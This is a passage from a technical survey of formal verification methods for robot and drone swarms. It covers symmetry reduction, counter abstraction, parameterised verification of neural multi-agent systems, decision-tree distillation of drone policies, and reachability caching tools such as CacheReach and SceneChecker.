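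Trying every relabelling can take more time than it saves. Ip and Dill did this for a protocol that keeps the memories of three processors consistent. The number of states fell from 91,254 to 7,741, close to the maximum possible reduction, but the run took four and a half hours instead of 23 minutes. For twelve drones, a checker would have to try 479 million relabellings for each new state.

Full permutation symmetry avoids the problem, even though its group is the largest. Any rearrangement is allowed, so the verifier can sort the list of local states. The lists (7, 3, 7, 1) and (3, 7, 1, 7) both become (1, 3, 7, 7), so they belong to the same orbit. Sorting twelve entries takes a few dozen comparisons.

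With a smaller group, the sorted list may lie outside the orbit. Suppose four drones can talk only to their two fixed neighbours in a ring. The allowed relabellings are the rotations and reflections of the ring, and none of them turns (2, 1, 3, 1) into (1, 1, 2, 3), because the two drones in state 1 are not neighbours. Rings are still easy to handle because *n* drones have only 2*n* relabellings to try. But this also means that merging states in a ring of twelve reduces their number by a factor of at most 24, instead of 479 million. The hard cases are groups that are too large to search and too restricted for sorting. If the swarm consists of several teams whose members are interchangeable, sorting within each team is enough.

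Sorting also requires that no drone's state refers to another drone by number. If drone 5 has stored "follow drone 3", moving drone 3 in the list means changing drone 5's memory as well. A table of radio links between drones is a graph, so checking whether two such tables are the same up to relabelling is graph isomorphism again, even when all drones are interchangeable. A drone whose policy has no memory and reacts only to the relative positions of its neighbours stores no such references.

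Where references are unavoidable, the verifier can sort each state partially and keep several representatives per orbit. This is sound for safety properties because the search still includes at least one state from every orbit. When Ip and Dill sorted only the most significant part of each state, their three-processor model had 9,002 states instead of 7,741, and the run took 13 minutes.

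## Exhaustive checks of discrete swarm models

Swarm researchers began with robots that follow a few hand-written rules. Such robots have so few local states that a model checker can sometimes check every state the swarm can reach. Researchers started using trained networks later, and they usually have to replace a network with something simpler before a model checker can handle it.

### Three robots on a grid

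In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) checked whether all the robots in a swarm are eventually connected under the Alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep the swarm within radio range. A robot normally drives straight ahead. If it loses contact with another robot and has fewer than α contacts left, it turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction.

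The robots move on a square grid and face one of four directions. An ordinary model records each robot's cell and heading. Antuña and colleagues instead fixed one robot at cell (0, 0), facing north, and described the others relative to it. When this reference robot drives north, the model moves all the others south. All shifted and turned copies of a formation become a single state, so the method uses geometric symmetry without changing the model checker, NuSMV.

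An 8 × 8 grid has 64 cells and four headings, so each formation has 256 copies. The new model needs an extra variable with two values, which leaves a 128-fold reduction in the number of conceivable states, from 402.7 million to 3.1 million for three robots that take turns in a fixed order. The reduction in reachable states depends on who may move when:

| Order of moves | Reachable states, ordinary model | Reachable states, relative model | Reduction factor |
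|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed turns | 1.1 million | 0.2 million | about 5.5 |
| Turns in random order | 48.4 million | 0.7 million | about 70 |
| Any order, but every robot eventually moves | 68.1 million | 0.5 million | about 140 |

With three robots on a 6 × 6 grid, the check took 7 minutes instead of almost 10 hours. The largest grid NuSMV could check for three robots grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16. Adding a fourth robot made the check much harder than enlarging the grid did. On the 6 × 6 grid, the check for four robots did not finish within five days, although NuSMV found a violation once Antuña and colleagues restricted the starting positions.

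The property holds for three robots on grids of up to 4 × 4 cells, but it fails on a 5 × 5 grid, where all three robots can end up driving south forever with one of them out of range. A proof for a small grid therefore does not establish the property for a larger one.

Antuña and colleagues did not merge states that differ only by swapping robots. With three robots, merging them would have reduced the number of states by at most another factor of six. If the robots take turns in a fixed order, the limit is a factor of three, because swapping two robots reverses that order.

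### Any number of robots

Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, tried to check, for all swarm sizes at once, whether a property such as "the probability of a jam is at most 1 per cent" holds. Each robot in their model is a copy of one small state machine whose transitions have probabilities.

Checking that a property holds for every number of components is called parameterised verification, and it is undecidable in general, even without probabilities. In the classic argument, a system of *n* components simulates the first *n* steps of an arbitrary computer program. The property "the program has not halted" then holds for every *n* exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

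Lomuscio and Pirovano therefore use a procedure that sometimes gives no answer. It builds a model that records which local states are occupied, but not how many robots are in each. If the property names particular robots, the model tracks those separately. This is coarser than the exact counts of the previous section, but one finite model covers swarms of every size.

Suppose some robots are resting in a nest and others are searching for food, so the abstract state is {resting, searching}. When a robot leaves the nest, this state doesn't show whether it was the last one there, so the model allows "resting" either to stay in the set or to drop out. The model is therefore an over-approximation, and even includes runs in which robots keep leaving the nest forever without emptying it.

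Lomuscio and Pirovano prove that if the probability of an event is at most *x* in the abstract model, regardless of which robot acts next, then it is at most *x* in every swarm with more robots than the property refers to. The smallest swarms need a separate check. If the probability exceeds *x* in the abstract model, the procedure reports failure, even though the real swarms may still satisfy the bound.

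In their foraging example, a resting robot starts searching with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. The procedure proved that, for any number of robots, the chance of bringing home two units of food in fewer than six steps is at most 0.5, but it could not prove a limit of 0.25. The proven bound is less surprising given that only one robot acts in each step, so a thousand searching robots would take a thousand steps to make one move each.

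Building the model took between 0.1 and 140 seconds for 18 of 25 settings, and the other seven reached the 150-second time limit. One of the larger models had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. Checking a property on a finished model took about 0.05 seconds.

Earlier counting methods required identical robots, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out. The journal version, Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, allows several types of robot, with any number of each. In one example, robots with and without position sensors move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. The sensors can be wrong by up to two units either way, with all five possible readings equally likely. A robot with a sensor stops at a reading of 20 or more and signals the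 others to stop.

At position 18, a sensor reads 20 with probability 0.2. If each of *n* robots takes one reading there, the chance that at least one signals too early is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20 per cent for one robot and 79 per cent for seven. The abstract model, which has to cover every *n*, gives a maximum error probability of 1. This is the correct limit for arbitrarily large swarms, but it is useless to someone deploying seven robots. A model that tracks seven robots with sensors individually has 15.7 million states and took about 16 minutes to build and check.

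The number of local states limits the method more than the number of robots does. With *k* local states, there are up to 2ᵏ sets of occupied states. The coarse drone grid from the first section has 400 local states, which gives about 10¹²⁰ sets. This is far more than the 10²⁶ joint states of ten drones. A neural policy that reacts to positions would therefore need a different abstraction.

### Asking the network in every state

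A model checker can also run the trained networks themselves. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025), the search starts from one state, runs the network of the agent whose turn it is, and follows only the action this network selects. It repeats this for every state it reaches. The probabilities the checker computes are exact for the model and these networks, provided each agent always takes the action its network scores highest.

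In one test, three agents collected coins on a 4 × 4 grid. In 47 seconds, the search reached 199 states and found that the agents collide with probability 0.36. In a much simpler betting game, the method handled over 100 agents, whereas a search through all possible actions ran out of memory with 24 agents. But the time per state grew exponentially with the number of agents.

Gross gives each agent its own network and does not use symmetry. If the agents shared a network and met the other conditions for permutation symmetry, the search could run the network for only one state per orbit. The method also assumes that every agent sees the whole state, but drones with short-range sensors do not.

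### Replacing networks with decision trees

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies drones that see only their surroundings and send each other messages. Three, five or seven drones have up to 200 steps to find three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, each drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells.

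Farooq and Iqbal used policy distillation to replace each network with a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as "is the nearest target within two cells?" that ends in an action. For each drone, they recorded 100,000 of the network's decisions in simulation and fitted a tree with about 1,800 questions to them. For five drones, the tree chose the same action as the network in 97.9 per cent of 20,000 situations set aside for testing. Trees that used only the raw observations reached 78.2 per cent, which means that much of the agreement comes from hand-picked inputs such as the distance to the nearest target.

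They then translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. Because the trees are imperfect, the model sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one. For five drones, 16 of the 18 properties met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the threshold of 1 per cent. The probability of finding all three targets was 43.8 per cent, short of the required 50 per cent, and the drones did not specialise in different roles as often as required.

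Farooq and Iqbal call the drones homogeneous but do not state that the verified networks share weights. Their earlier paper on the communication method, *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), describes parameter sharing, so the verified networks probably share weights too.

Even then, fitting a separate tree to each drone can break the symmetry, because two trees fitted to different samples of the same network's decisions will usually give different outputs for some inputs. Fitting a single tree to the decisions of all the drones would avoid this.

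### Adding up the risk over all pairs

The joint model of all the drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal check collisions for two drones at a time. They add up the results with the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide), summed over all pairs

Farooq and Iqbal build a separate model for every pair of drones, which means 10 models for five drones and 21 for seven. If the drones were interchangeable, one model would be enough. The whole verification took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. If all the time for seven drones were split equally among the 21 pairs, each pair would take about 11 minutes. PRISM also has a built-in option for merging states of symmetric components, but Farooq and Iqbal do not report using it.

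Checking only one pair of drones would not have been enough, because the pairs are not equivalent. The drones start in random places, so a symmetric model of seven drones would give every pair the same risk, but the computed risks range from 0.008 to 0.042 per cent.

Symmetry reduces the number of checks but does not lower the union bound on the risk of any collision. For example, 20 interchangeable drones form 190 pairs. If each pair collides with probability 0.0001, the bound is 190 × 0.0001 = 0.019. The verifier needs to calculate the risk for only one pair, but the other 189 pairs can still collide. If the collisions were independent, the true risk would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁹⁰ = 0.0188, so the bound would be almost exact.

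At the same risk per pair, the bound passes 1 at 142 drones and no longer limits the probability of a collision. To keep the total for 20 drones below 1 per cent, each pair's risk must be below about 0.00005. If a proof shows that a pair can never collide, the total is zero for any number of drones.

Summing over pairs also adds up their errors. While two drones follow their trees, the model moves the others at random, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated flights. This is not an over-approximation, so a pair may look safer than it is. Farooq and Iqbal put the error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, based on a test with half as many flights. For 21 pairs, this adds up to 1.68 points, which is above the threshold of 1 per cent, although they write that the total would still be well below it. Their results look much better than this worst case. For seven drones, the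 sum was 0.41 per cent and simulation gave 0.38.

### From the tree back to the network

A tree that matches its network on 97.9 per cent of decisions differs from it about four times in a flight of 200 steps, and one difference can be enough to cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound that adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the tree's collision probability. They call it vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Even for a single tree, guaranteeing a collision probability of at most 1 per cent would require the disagreement rate to fall from 1 in 48 decisions to about 1 in 29,000.

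They therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated flights and compared the results, in per cent, with those for the trees:

| Property | Trees, model checking | Networks, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| At least one target found | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| All three targets found | 43.8 | 48.2 |
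| Coordinated capture of a target | 82.4 | 86.1 |

The networks did slightly better than the trees on all six properties, which is reassuring, but this may not happen with another swarm. The differences are larger than the reported 95 per cent margins of error, so they are probably real.

About 20 of the 10,000 simulated flights ended in a collision, which puts the risk for the actual networks well below 1 per cent, at least on this grid and with random starting positions. The tree is therefore almost unnecessary for checking the collision threshold. It is more useful for finding out why drones collide, because an engineer can trace a collision back to the 8 to 15 questions that led to it.

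Much stricter thresholds require many more simulated flights. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million flights without a collision. Model checking can compute a probability that small for the trees, but the result would not apply to the real drones without a much tighter bound on the disagreement between the trees and the networks.

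## A proof method for any number of agents with the same network

Lomuscio and Pirovano's procedure covers any number of robots that follow hand-written rules, while Gross's method covers a fixed number of agents that run trained networks. In 2023, Kouvaros still listed swarms with any number of neural agents as future work. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) then presented a method for them. It determines whether a property holds for every swarm size at once, provided that all agents are copies of one template and the property covers a fixed number of steps.

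### The agent template

An agent's local state has two parts. The private state *s* holds facts about the agent itself, such as its battery charge. The percept *p* is the latest output of its network. In every step, each agent i goes through the same cycle:

aᵢ ∈ prot(sᵢ, pᵢ)

sᵢ′ = tr(sᵢ, pᵢ, aᵢ, A, b)

pᵢ′ = f(sᵢ′, pᵢ, e′)

In the first line, the agent picks an action from those that a hand-written protocol allows in its local state. If the protocol allows several, the verifier has to consider each of them. In the second line, a fixed rule computes the new private state from the agent's own action, the environment's action b, and the set A of all actions the agents performed in this step. In the third line, the shared neural network f computes a new percept from the agent's new private state, its old percept, and the environment's new state e′. The environment's rule also depends on the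 agents only through A.

The method relies on A being a set. If three agents guard and five rest, A is {guard, rest}, and it is the same if five guard and three rest. No agent can tell who performed an action or how many did. In an older model for a fixed number of agents, from *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020), every agent receives the full list of who did what.

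The network here produces a percept, while the policy in a typical learned swarm chooses an action. An engineer could make the percept the chosen action and have the protocol allow only that action. But all agents in this model start in the same local state and observe the same environment, so they would then always act alike, and a swarm of any size would behave like a single agent. Agents can differ only when the protocol allows more than one action.

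### Two agents guarding a colony

Kouvaros and colleagues illustrate the model with a game in which agents must guard their colony. In the small version, two agents start with 2 points of health each. An agent loses 1 point if it guards and gains 1 point if it rests while the other guards. If neither guards, both lose 2 points. The network takes an agent's health as input and classifies the agent as willing to guard (2 points or more), only able to rest (1 point) or expired (0 points). A willing agent may still choose to rest.

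| Health of the two agents | What they do | Health afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Both guard | 1 and 1 |
| 2 and 2 | One guards, the other rests | 1 and 3, or 3 and 1 |
| 2 and 2 | Both rest | 0 and 0 |
| 3 and 1 | The first guards | 2 and 2 |
| 3 and 1 | Both rest | 1 and 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Both rest | 0 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | The survivor rests | 0 and 0 |

The full model has seven states. "3 and 1" and "1 and 0" each have a mirror image with the labels swapped, so the states form five orbits.

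If the agents take turns, they return to 2 points each after every second step and can survive forever. If both rest in the first step, both die in that step. The property "on some path, both agents are alive after *k* steps" is therefore true for every *k*, while "on all paths, both agents are alive after *k* steps" is false for *k* = 1. The method handles both kinds of property, but a single formula cannot mix them.

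### The first few agents and the zero-one agent

The property "any two agents are alive after *k* steps" refers to two agents at a time, and in general a property refers to *m* agents. Because all agents are copies with the same starting state, the verifier only has to check agents 1 to *m*, just as one pair of drones can represent all pairs. This requires the *m* agents to be different from one another. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) states this condition, but the 2024 definition omits it. Without it, "on some path, the first agent is alive and the second is dead" would have to hold even when both are the same agent. The omission does not affect the published experiments, which only check whether agents are alive.

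The verifier replaces all the other agents with a single zero-one agent. Its state assigns each local state a one if at least one of the replaced agents occupies it, and a zero otherwise. A counter abstraction would also record how many agents occupy each local state.

Suppose the others have 1 or 3 points of health, the maximum is 4, and agents 1 and 2 are resting. The zero-one agent's state is {1, 3}. For each occupied state, it selects one or more of the allowed actions. Agents with 1 point have to rest, which leaves three possibilities:

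- If all agents with 3 points guard, everyone ends up with 2 points, and the new state is {2}.
- If some of them guard and others rest, the new state is {2, 4}.
- If all of them rest, nobody is guarding, and the new state is {0, 1}.

With health values from 0 to 4, the zero-one agent has at most 31 states, whether it represents one agent or a million.

### Why larger swarms can do what smaller ones can

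One model simulates another if it can match every step the other takes while the same facts remain true of agents 1 to *m* in both models. The proof method depends on three results, each showing that one model simulates another.

A larger swarm simulates a smaller one because an added agent can copy an existing one. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are taking turns to guard, and agent 3 joins them. Agent 3 starts in the same state as agent 1 and can choose the same action. If agent 1 guards and agent 2 rests, the set of actions is {guard, rest} with or without agent 3, so the health of agents 1 and 2 changes in the same way. Agent 3 also ends up in the same state as agent 1, so its network produces the same percept and it can copy agent 1 again in the next step.

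The abstract model consists of agents 1 to *m*, the zero-one agent and the environment, and it simulates every swarm with more than *m* agents. The verifier can turn any run of the real swarm into a run of the abstract model by recording which local states the other agents occupy.

Conversely, for any fixed *b*, a large enough swarm can simulate the abstract model for *b* steps. The zero-one agent can send agents out of a local state repeatedly without emptying it, which no finite swarm can do forever. If each state allows at most two actions, 2ᵇ agents in addition to the first *m* are enough for *b* steps. Whenever the zero-one agent selects both actions in a state, half of the agents there take one and half take the other, so at least one agent is left for every branch after *b* steps.

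The abstract model produces no false alarms over a fixed number of steps, because every violation in it also occurs in some real swarm. Lomuscio and Pirovano's similar abstraction does not guarantee this.

### Which checks are needed

For a property on all paths, Kouvaros and colleagues check the abstract model and the swarm of exactly *m* agents. The property holds for every swarm with at least *m* agents if and only if it holds for both. For a property on some path, they look for the smallest number of agents, *n*, whose swarm simulates the abstract model for the required number of steps, and then check every swarm from *m* to *n* agents.

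Some properties become true only once a swarm is large enough. For such properties, Kouvaros and Lomuscio introduced the emergence threshold, a number, not necessarily the smallest, such that the property holds for every swarm with at least that many agents. They distinguish it from a cutoff, a swarm size that is sufficient for evaluating any formula about the system. A cutoff does not always exist. They illustrate why size matters with a rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation until an eleventh joins and the formation breaks up.

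In the 2024 method, if a property that must hold on all paths passes the abstract check, *m* + 1 is an emergence threshold for it. If it fails the check, it has no threshold. For a property that need only hold on some path, *n* is a threshold if the swarm of size *n* has the property. Otherwise, the property has no threshold.

The copying argument makes some of these checks unnecessary. If a few agents can achieve something on some path, a larger swarm can too, so checking the swarm of *m* agents is enough to determine whether the property holds for all sizes. If it fails there, the verifier can find the smallest threshold by adding one agent at a time, using *n* only as the point at which to stop searching. For a property on all paths, any path that violates it in a small swarm is also possible in a larger one. So if the abstract check passes, the property also holds for the swarm of *m*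 agents.

It also follows that adding agents can never make a false guarantee true in this model. Suppose an engineer wants to show that every drone always learns about a target within five steps when there are at least ten drones. If this can fail with three drones, it can also fail with ten or a hundred. Only properties that need to hold on just one path can have a threshold above the minimum number of agents.

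### The experiment

Kouvaros and colleagues trained four agents together, all with the same network, on a harsher version of the game. An agent loses 2 health points for guarding and gains 1 for resting, and every agent loses 3 if the colony is unguarded. Agents start with 3 points and can have at most 4. The network has one input, the agent's health, followed by two hidden layers of four ReLU units each and two outputs that estimate the value of resting and of guarding.

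To check a given model, they used VENMAS, a tool that translates the question into linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, a variable that is either 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU unit is on. They asked whether two agents can both be alive after two to five steps on some path. These are the times for each check, in seconds:

| Agents in the swarm | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
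|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 (false) | 5.49 (false) | 61.47 (false) |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133.28 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.74 | 95.83 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.58 | over an hour | over an hour |

For two steps, the property holds for every swarm of at least two agents. For three to five steps, it is false for two agents and true for three, so three is an emergence threshold. For these longer periods, the size *n* that simulates the abstract model is also three, whereas the general argument above would require 34 agents for five steps. Kouvaros and colleagues ran the checks with four to six agents to show how the computation grows with the size of the swarm, not because they were needed for the proof.

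The threshold can be checked by hand. When one of two agents guards and the other rests, their total health falls by 1 point. After two such steps each has 2 points, and in the third step either the one who guards dies or, if nobody guards, both die, whatever the network does. With three agents, the guard loses 2 points and the other two gain 1 each, so the total can stay level. If agents with 3 or 4 points can choose to guard, their healths can go from (3, 3, 3) to (4, 4, 1), (2, 4, 2), (3, 2, 3), (1, 3, 4) and back to (2, 4, 2), and the last three steps can then repeat forever.

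Kouvaros and colleagues also checked whether two or three agents are certain to be alive on all paths. On the abstract model, the checks that finished took from 0.66 seconds for two agents and one step to 2,196.70 seconds, or about 37 minutes, for three agents and five steps. The checks for three and six steps reached the one-hour limit for both numbers of agents. Every check that finished showed that survival is not certain, because all agents can rest at the same time, however many there are. Expired agents stay expired in this game, so the failure after one step means that the property also fails in the cases where the solver ran out of time.

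The experiment therefore includes no successful proof that a property holds on all paths, which is what a claim such as "no drone ever leaves the corridor" requires. The network is also tiny. Health is a whole number from 0 to 4, so the network has only five possible inputs, and a five-row table could replace it. The results show that the procedure works, but they give little evidence of how well it would work on a network that takes distances and velocities as inputs.

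### Agents that count or take up space

The copying argument fails when the outcome depends on how many agents take an action. Suppose a colony is safe only if at least two agents guard it. If agent 1 guards and agent 2 rests, the colony is unsafe. If agent 3 joins and copies agent 1, the colony has two guards and is safe, so the larger swarm does not reproduce the smaller one's outcome.

Many learned swarms count in this sense. In a Deep Sets network, a duplicate neighbour changes the sum. An average usually changes too, because the duplicated neighbour gets twice the weight. A maximum or minimum, such as the highest alarm level among the other agents, does not change.

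A more basic problem is that an exact copy of a drone would have to be in the same place as the original, so the two would collide. The template has only one starting state, so if that state includes position, all the drones start in the same place. The protocol could let each drone choose a launch pad in the first step, but then it would also have to let several drones choose the same pad.

Akintunde and colleagues tested their model for a fixed number of agents on aircraft with a neural collision-avoidance system. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, the environment in the 2024 model receives only the set {climb, descend}. This set does not identify which aircraft climbed, so the environment cannot track the distance between them.

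Limited sensor range is easier to include than bodies that take up space. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2015 model, robots with hand-written rules move on a grid, and each robot receives the set of actions its neighbours perform. Two robots can occupy the same cell, so a copy of a robot can travel with the original.

The 2024 method is best suited to agents that affect one another through yes-or-no facts, such as whether somebody has raised the alarm, whether the radio channel is busy, or whether a drone has found the target. It could check decisions based on these facts for any number of drones, while another method checks that the drones keep their distance. It can also cover the loss of drones, since a destroyed drone is much like an expired agent, and the proof then has no upper limit on the number of drones at the start.

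The fixed number of steps is another limitation. A drone that repeats its control cycle ten times a second completes five steps in half a second. Five steps cover a useful period only if each step represents a larger decision, such as which area to search next.

Kouvaros and colleagues justify this restriction by citing an earlier proof that the problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues have since pointed out an error in that proof, which builds a discontinuous function from ReLU units even though any finite combination of them is continuous. Their own proof of undecidability uses networks with memory. The earlier conclusion probably still holds, because a closed loop can give even a memoryless network a kind of memory by feeding its output back as its next input.

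### A fixed number of agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues' verifier allows agents to have positions, individual actions and memory, but it needs a fixed number of agents. They tested it on teams of two and four agents that have to spread out over the same number of landmarks without colliding. Each policy has two recurrent layers of eight units, which provide its memory. The agents can start anywhere in a square, and the properties cover up to nine steps. Each check had a limit of 10,000 seconds, and the time needed grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

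One property was that the first agent keeps returning to a landmark, and the other was that it reaches a landmark and stays there. According to the formulas as printed, the agent satisfies the second property but not the first, which is impossible because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the first property. The two formulas were probably swapped. If so, the agent keeps returning to a landmark but does not stay.

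These policies take the positions of all agents and landmarks as input, which is 4*n* numbers for *n* agents. A network trained for two agents therefore cannot run in a swarm of four, and a proof for any number of agents would need a different architecture.

The verifier can also prove that some properties hold forever, although Hosseini and colleagues tested this only on single agents. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units that balances a pole on a cart, it proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole never falls. It is also faster than its predecessors. For a simulated moon lander over ten steps, it took 396 to 553 seconds, while the previous method took 1,392 to 2,241.

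*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists memory and multiple agents as open problems for verification more generally. When agents have memory, the verifier has to work out which hidden states can arise. An over-approximation may include hidden states that no sequence of observations could produce, and these can cause false alarms. For cooperating agents, Marzari and colleagues suggest checking separately whether each one can reach a hidden state in which it chooses an unsafe action. If the agents share a network and can reach the same hidden states, one check is enough for all of them. But Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks guarantee the safety of the whole team. For example, two drones may each reasonably decide to fly through the same gap and collide.

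Kouvaros and colleagues announced two extensions of their method in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, also from 2024. One is for agents that do not all act at the same time, and the other is for strategic properties, which concern what a group of agents can bring about. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have been published. The more recent method of Farooq and Iqbal covers only fixed numbers of drones.

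The copying argument still works if agents have memory, as they would with recurrent networks. A copy that starts with the same memory as the original and receives the same inputs will always have the same memory. The template already feeds an agent's old percept back into its network, so the percept could serve as the hidden state.

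## Reachability calculations reused across symmetric motions

For continuous motion, a verifier can compute a reachable set, which contains every state a drone can reach from its possible starting states within a given time. Most tools divide the flight into short time slices and over-approximate the reachable set for each slice. Together these sets form a reachtube. If the reachtube never touches a mast, the drone is certain to miss it.

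Each tube takes a lot of computation, but drones with the same network fly many legs (straight stretches between two waypoints) that differ only in where they start and which way they point. Geometric symmetry lets a verifier compute the tube for one leg and then shift or rotate it to fit the others.

### Moving a trajectory

The closed loop of a single drone, including its network, can be written as dx/dt = f(x, p), where x is the drone's state and p is the leg it is flying. Let γ be a transformation of states, such as a quarter turn followed by a shift, and let ρ do the same to the waypoints. The dynamics are equivariant if, for every state and every leg,

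Dγ(x) · f(x, p) = f(γ(x), ρ(p))

Here Dγ is the derivative of γ, which describes how rates of change transform. A shift leaves them unchanged, and a rotation rotates them. The left side is the drone's original motion, transformed along with the scene, and the right side is how the drone would move in the transformed scene.

Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations*, give a short proof that this condition is sufficient. Let x(t) be a trajectory on leg p, and let y(t) = γ(x(t)) be the transformed curve. By the chain rule,

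dy/dt = Dγ(x) · dx/dt = Dγ(x) · f(x, p) = f(γ(x), ρ(p)) = f(y, ρ(p))

so y obeys the equation of motion for the transformed leg. If each starting state has only one trajectory, as Sibai and colleagues assume, y must be the drone's trajectory on that leg. Applying this to every state in a starting set K gives

Reach(γ(K), ρ(p), t) = γ(Reach(K, p, t))

If a tool has computed a set R that contains Reach(K, p, t), then γ(R) contains the reachable set for the new leg, as long as that leg's starting set lies inside γ(K).

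The physics restricts which transformations qualify. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that, for quadrotors, gravity leaves only shifts and rotations about the vertical. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries* (2026) adds that drag must be equal in both horizontal directions. If the model includes gusts, the transformation must also leave the set of possible gusts unchanged.

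### Two drones on equal legs

Suppose drone A flies 100 metres east, from (0, 0) to (100, 0), where the first number is metres east and the second is metres north. Drone B flies 100 metres north, from (50, 20) to (50, 120). They run the same network at the same height, and each may start up to a metre off in either direction. A quarter turn anticlockwise, followed by a shift, turns A's leg into B's:

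(x, y) → (50 − y, 20 + x)

Velocities turn but do not shift, so ten metres per second east becomes ten metres per second north.

Suppose the verifier has computed that after five seconds, A is between 48 and 52 metres east and between 1.5 metres south and 1 metre north of its line. The verifier can then conclude, without another reachability calculation, that B is between 49 and 51.5 metres east and between 68 and 72 metres north at that time.

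The verifier still has to check the obstacles on each leg. A mast at (53, 70) is 1.5 metres from B's set. Moved back to A's leg, the mast is at (50, −3), also 1.5 metres from A's set, so the verifier can check the distance in either place. To rule out a collision between A and B, it has to compare their tubes one time slice at a time, because the drones may safely pass through the same place at different times.

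Other angles cause some loss of precision. If B flew north-east, A's square of starting positions would turn by 45 degrees and no longer cover all of B's, so the verifier would need a tube for A that allows starting errors of up to 1.41 metres. Tools that store only boxes aligned with the axes must also enclose each turned box in a larger one, which doubles the area of a square turned by 45 degrees.

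### CacheReach

Sibai and colleagues built the method into a tool called CacheReach. It converts every leg to a common coordinate frame, with the destination at the origin and the leg along one axis. It divides the starting states in this frame into grid cells and caches one tube per cell. When an agent begins a leg, CacheReach looks up the cells that its starting set touches, computes any missing tubes, and converts the tubes back to the leg's original coordinates.

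All agents use the same cache, so a tube computed for one drone's third leg may also work for another drone's first. This requires the agents to have the same dynamics and, in a learned swarm, the same network, which parameter sharing provides.

The tests used two models without neural networks. One was a linear system with three variables. The other was a fixed-wing aircraft, described by its speed, heading and position in a plane, that steers towards its next waypoint. These are the times in minutes with DryVR, an existing reachability tool, doing the underlying calculations:

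| Agents | Linear, no cache | Linear, with cache | Aircraft, no cache | Aircraft, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 3.71 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.163 | 10.78 | 8.20 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.187 | 15.47 | 10.59 |

Sibai and colleagues report that the cache cut calculation time by up to 66 per cent, although the largest reduction in these figures is 64 per cent, for three linear agents. The reduction was 32 per cent for three aircraft, and the cache made the calculation slower for a single linear agent. The linear agents flew shifted and turned copies of one S-shaped path, and about three quarters of their tubes came from the cache. The aircraft flew random crossing paths, and the cache supplied only about a quarter of their tubes. These times exclude the collision checks between agents, which the cache does not speed up.

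The common frame can also be used to prove safety without a time limit. Sibai and colleagues describe an aircraft on an endless path with an obstacle in the same relative position beside every leg. If the legs are equally long and the aircraft always ends one within the set of allowed starting states for the next, checking one leg proves that it will never hit an obstacle. This is an inductive invariant argument in the moving frame.

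### SceneChecker

*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2021) presents a tool for a single vehicle that follows a plan with up to 520 legs among fixed obstacles. The tool merges legs before computing anything. With shifts and rotations, all legs of equal length become one leg in the common frame. *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* (Sibai and Mitra, 2020) proves that every behaviour of the original model also occurs in the merged one, so if the merged model is safe, the plan is too.

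The merged leg has the obstacles of all the legs it replaces. Suppose one leg has a mast three metres to its left, and another has a mast three metres to its right. If the vehicle stays within two metres of the line, a single calculation proves both legs safe. But if it can drift four metres to the left on the second leg, the merged model gives a false alarm, because that leg has no mast on its left. The starting set is also larger, because the vehicle may enter the merged leg from any corner in the plan that leads into it.

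When the tube touches an obstacle, SceneChecker splits the merged leg into two groups of original legs and starts again. It repeats this until it proves safety or runs out of useful splits, when it returns "unknown". It never reports an actual collision. In a small example with a car and six legs, the first merged model had two legs and produced a false alarm. Splitting one of those two legs removed the false alarm.

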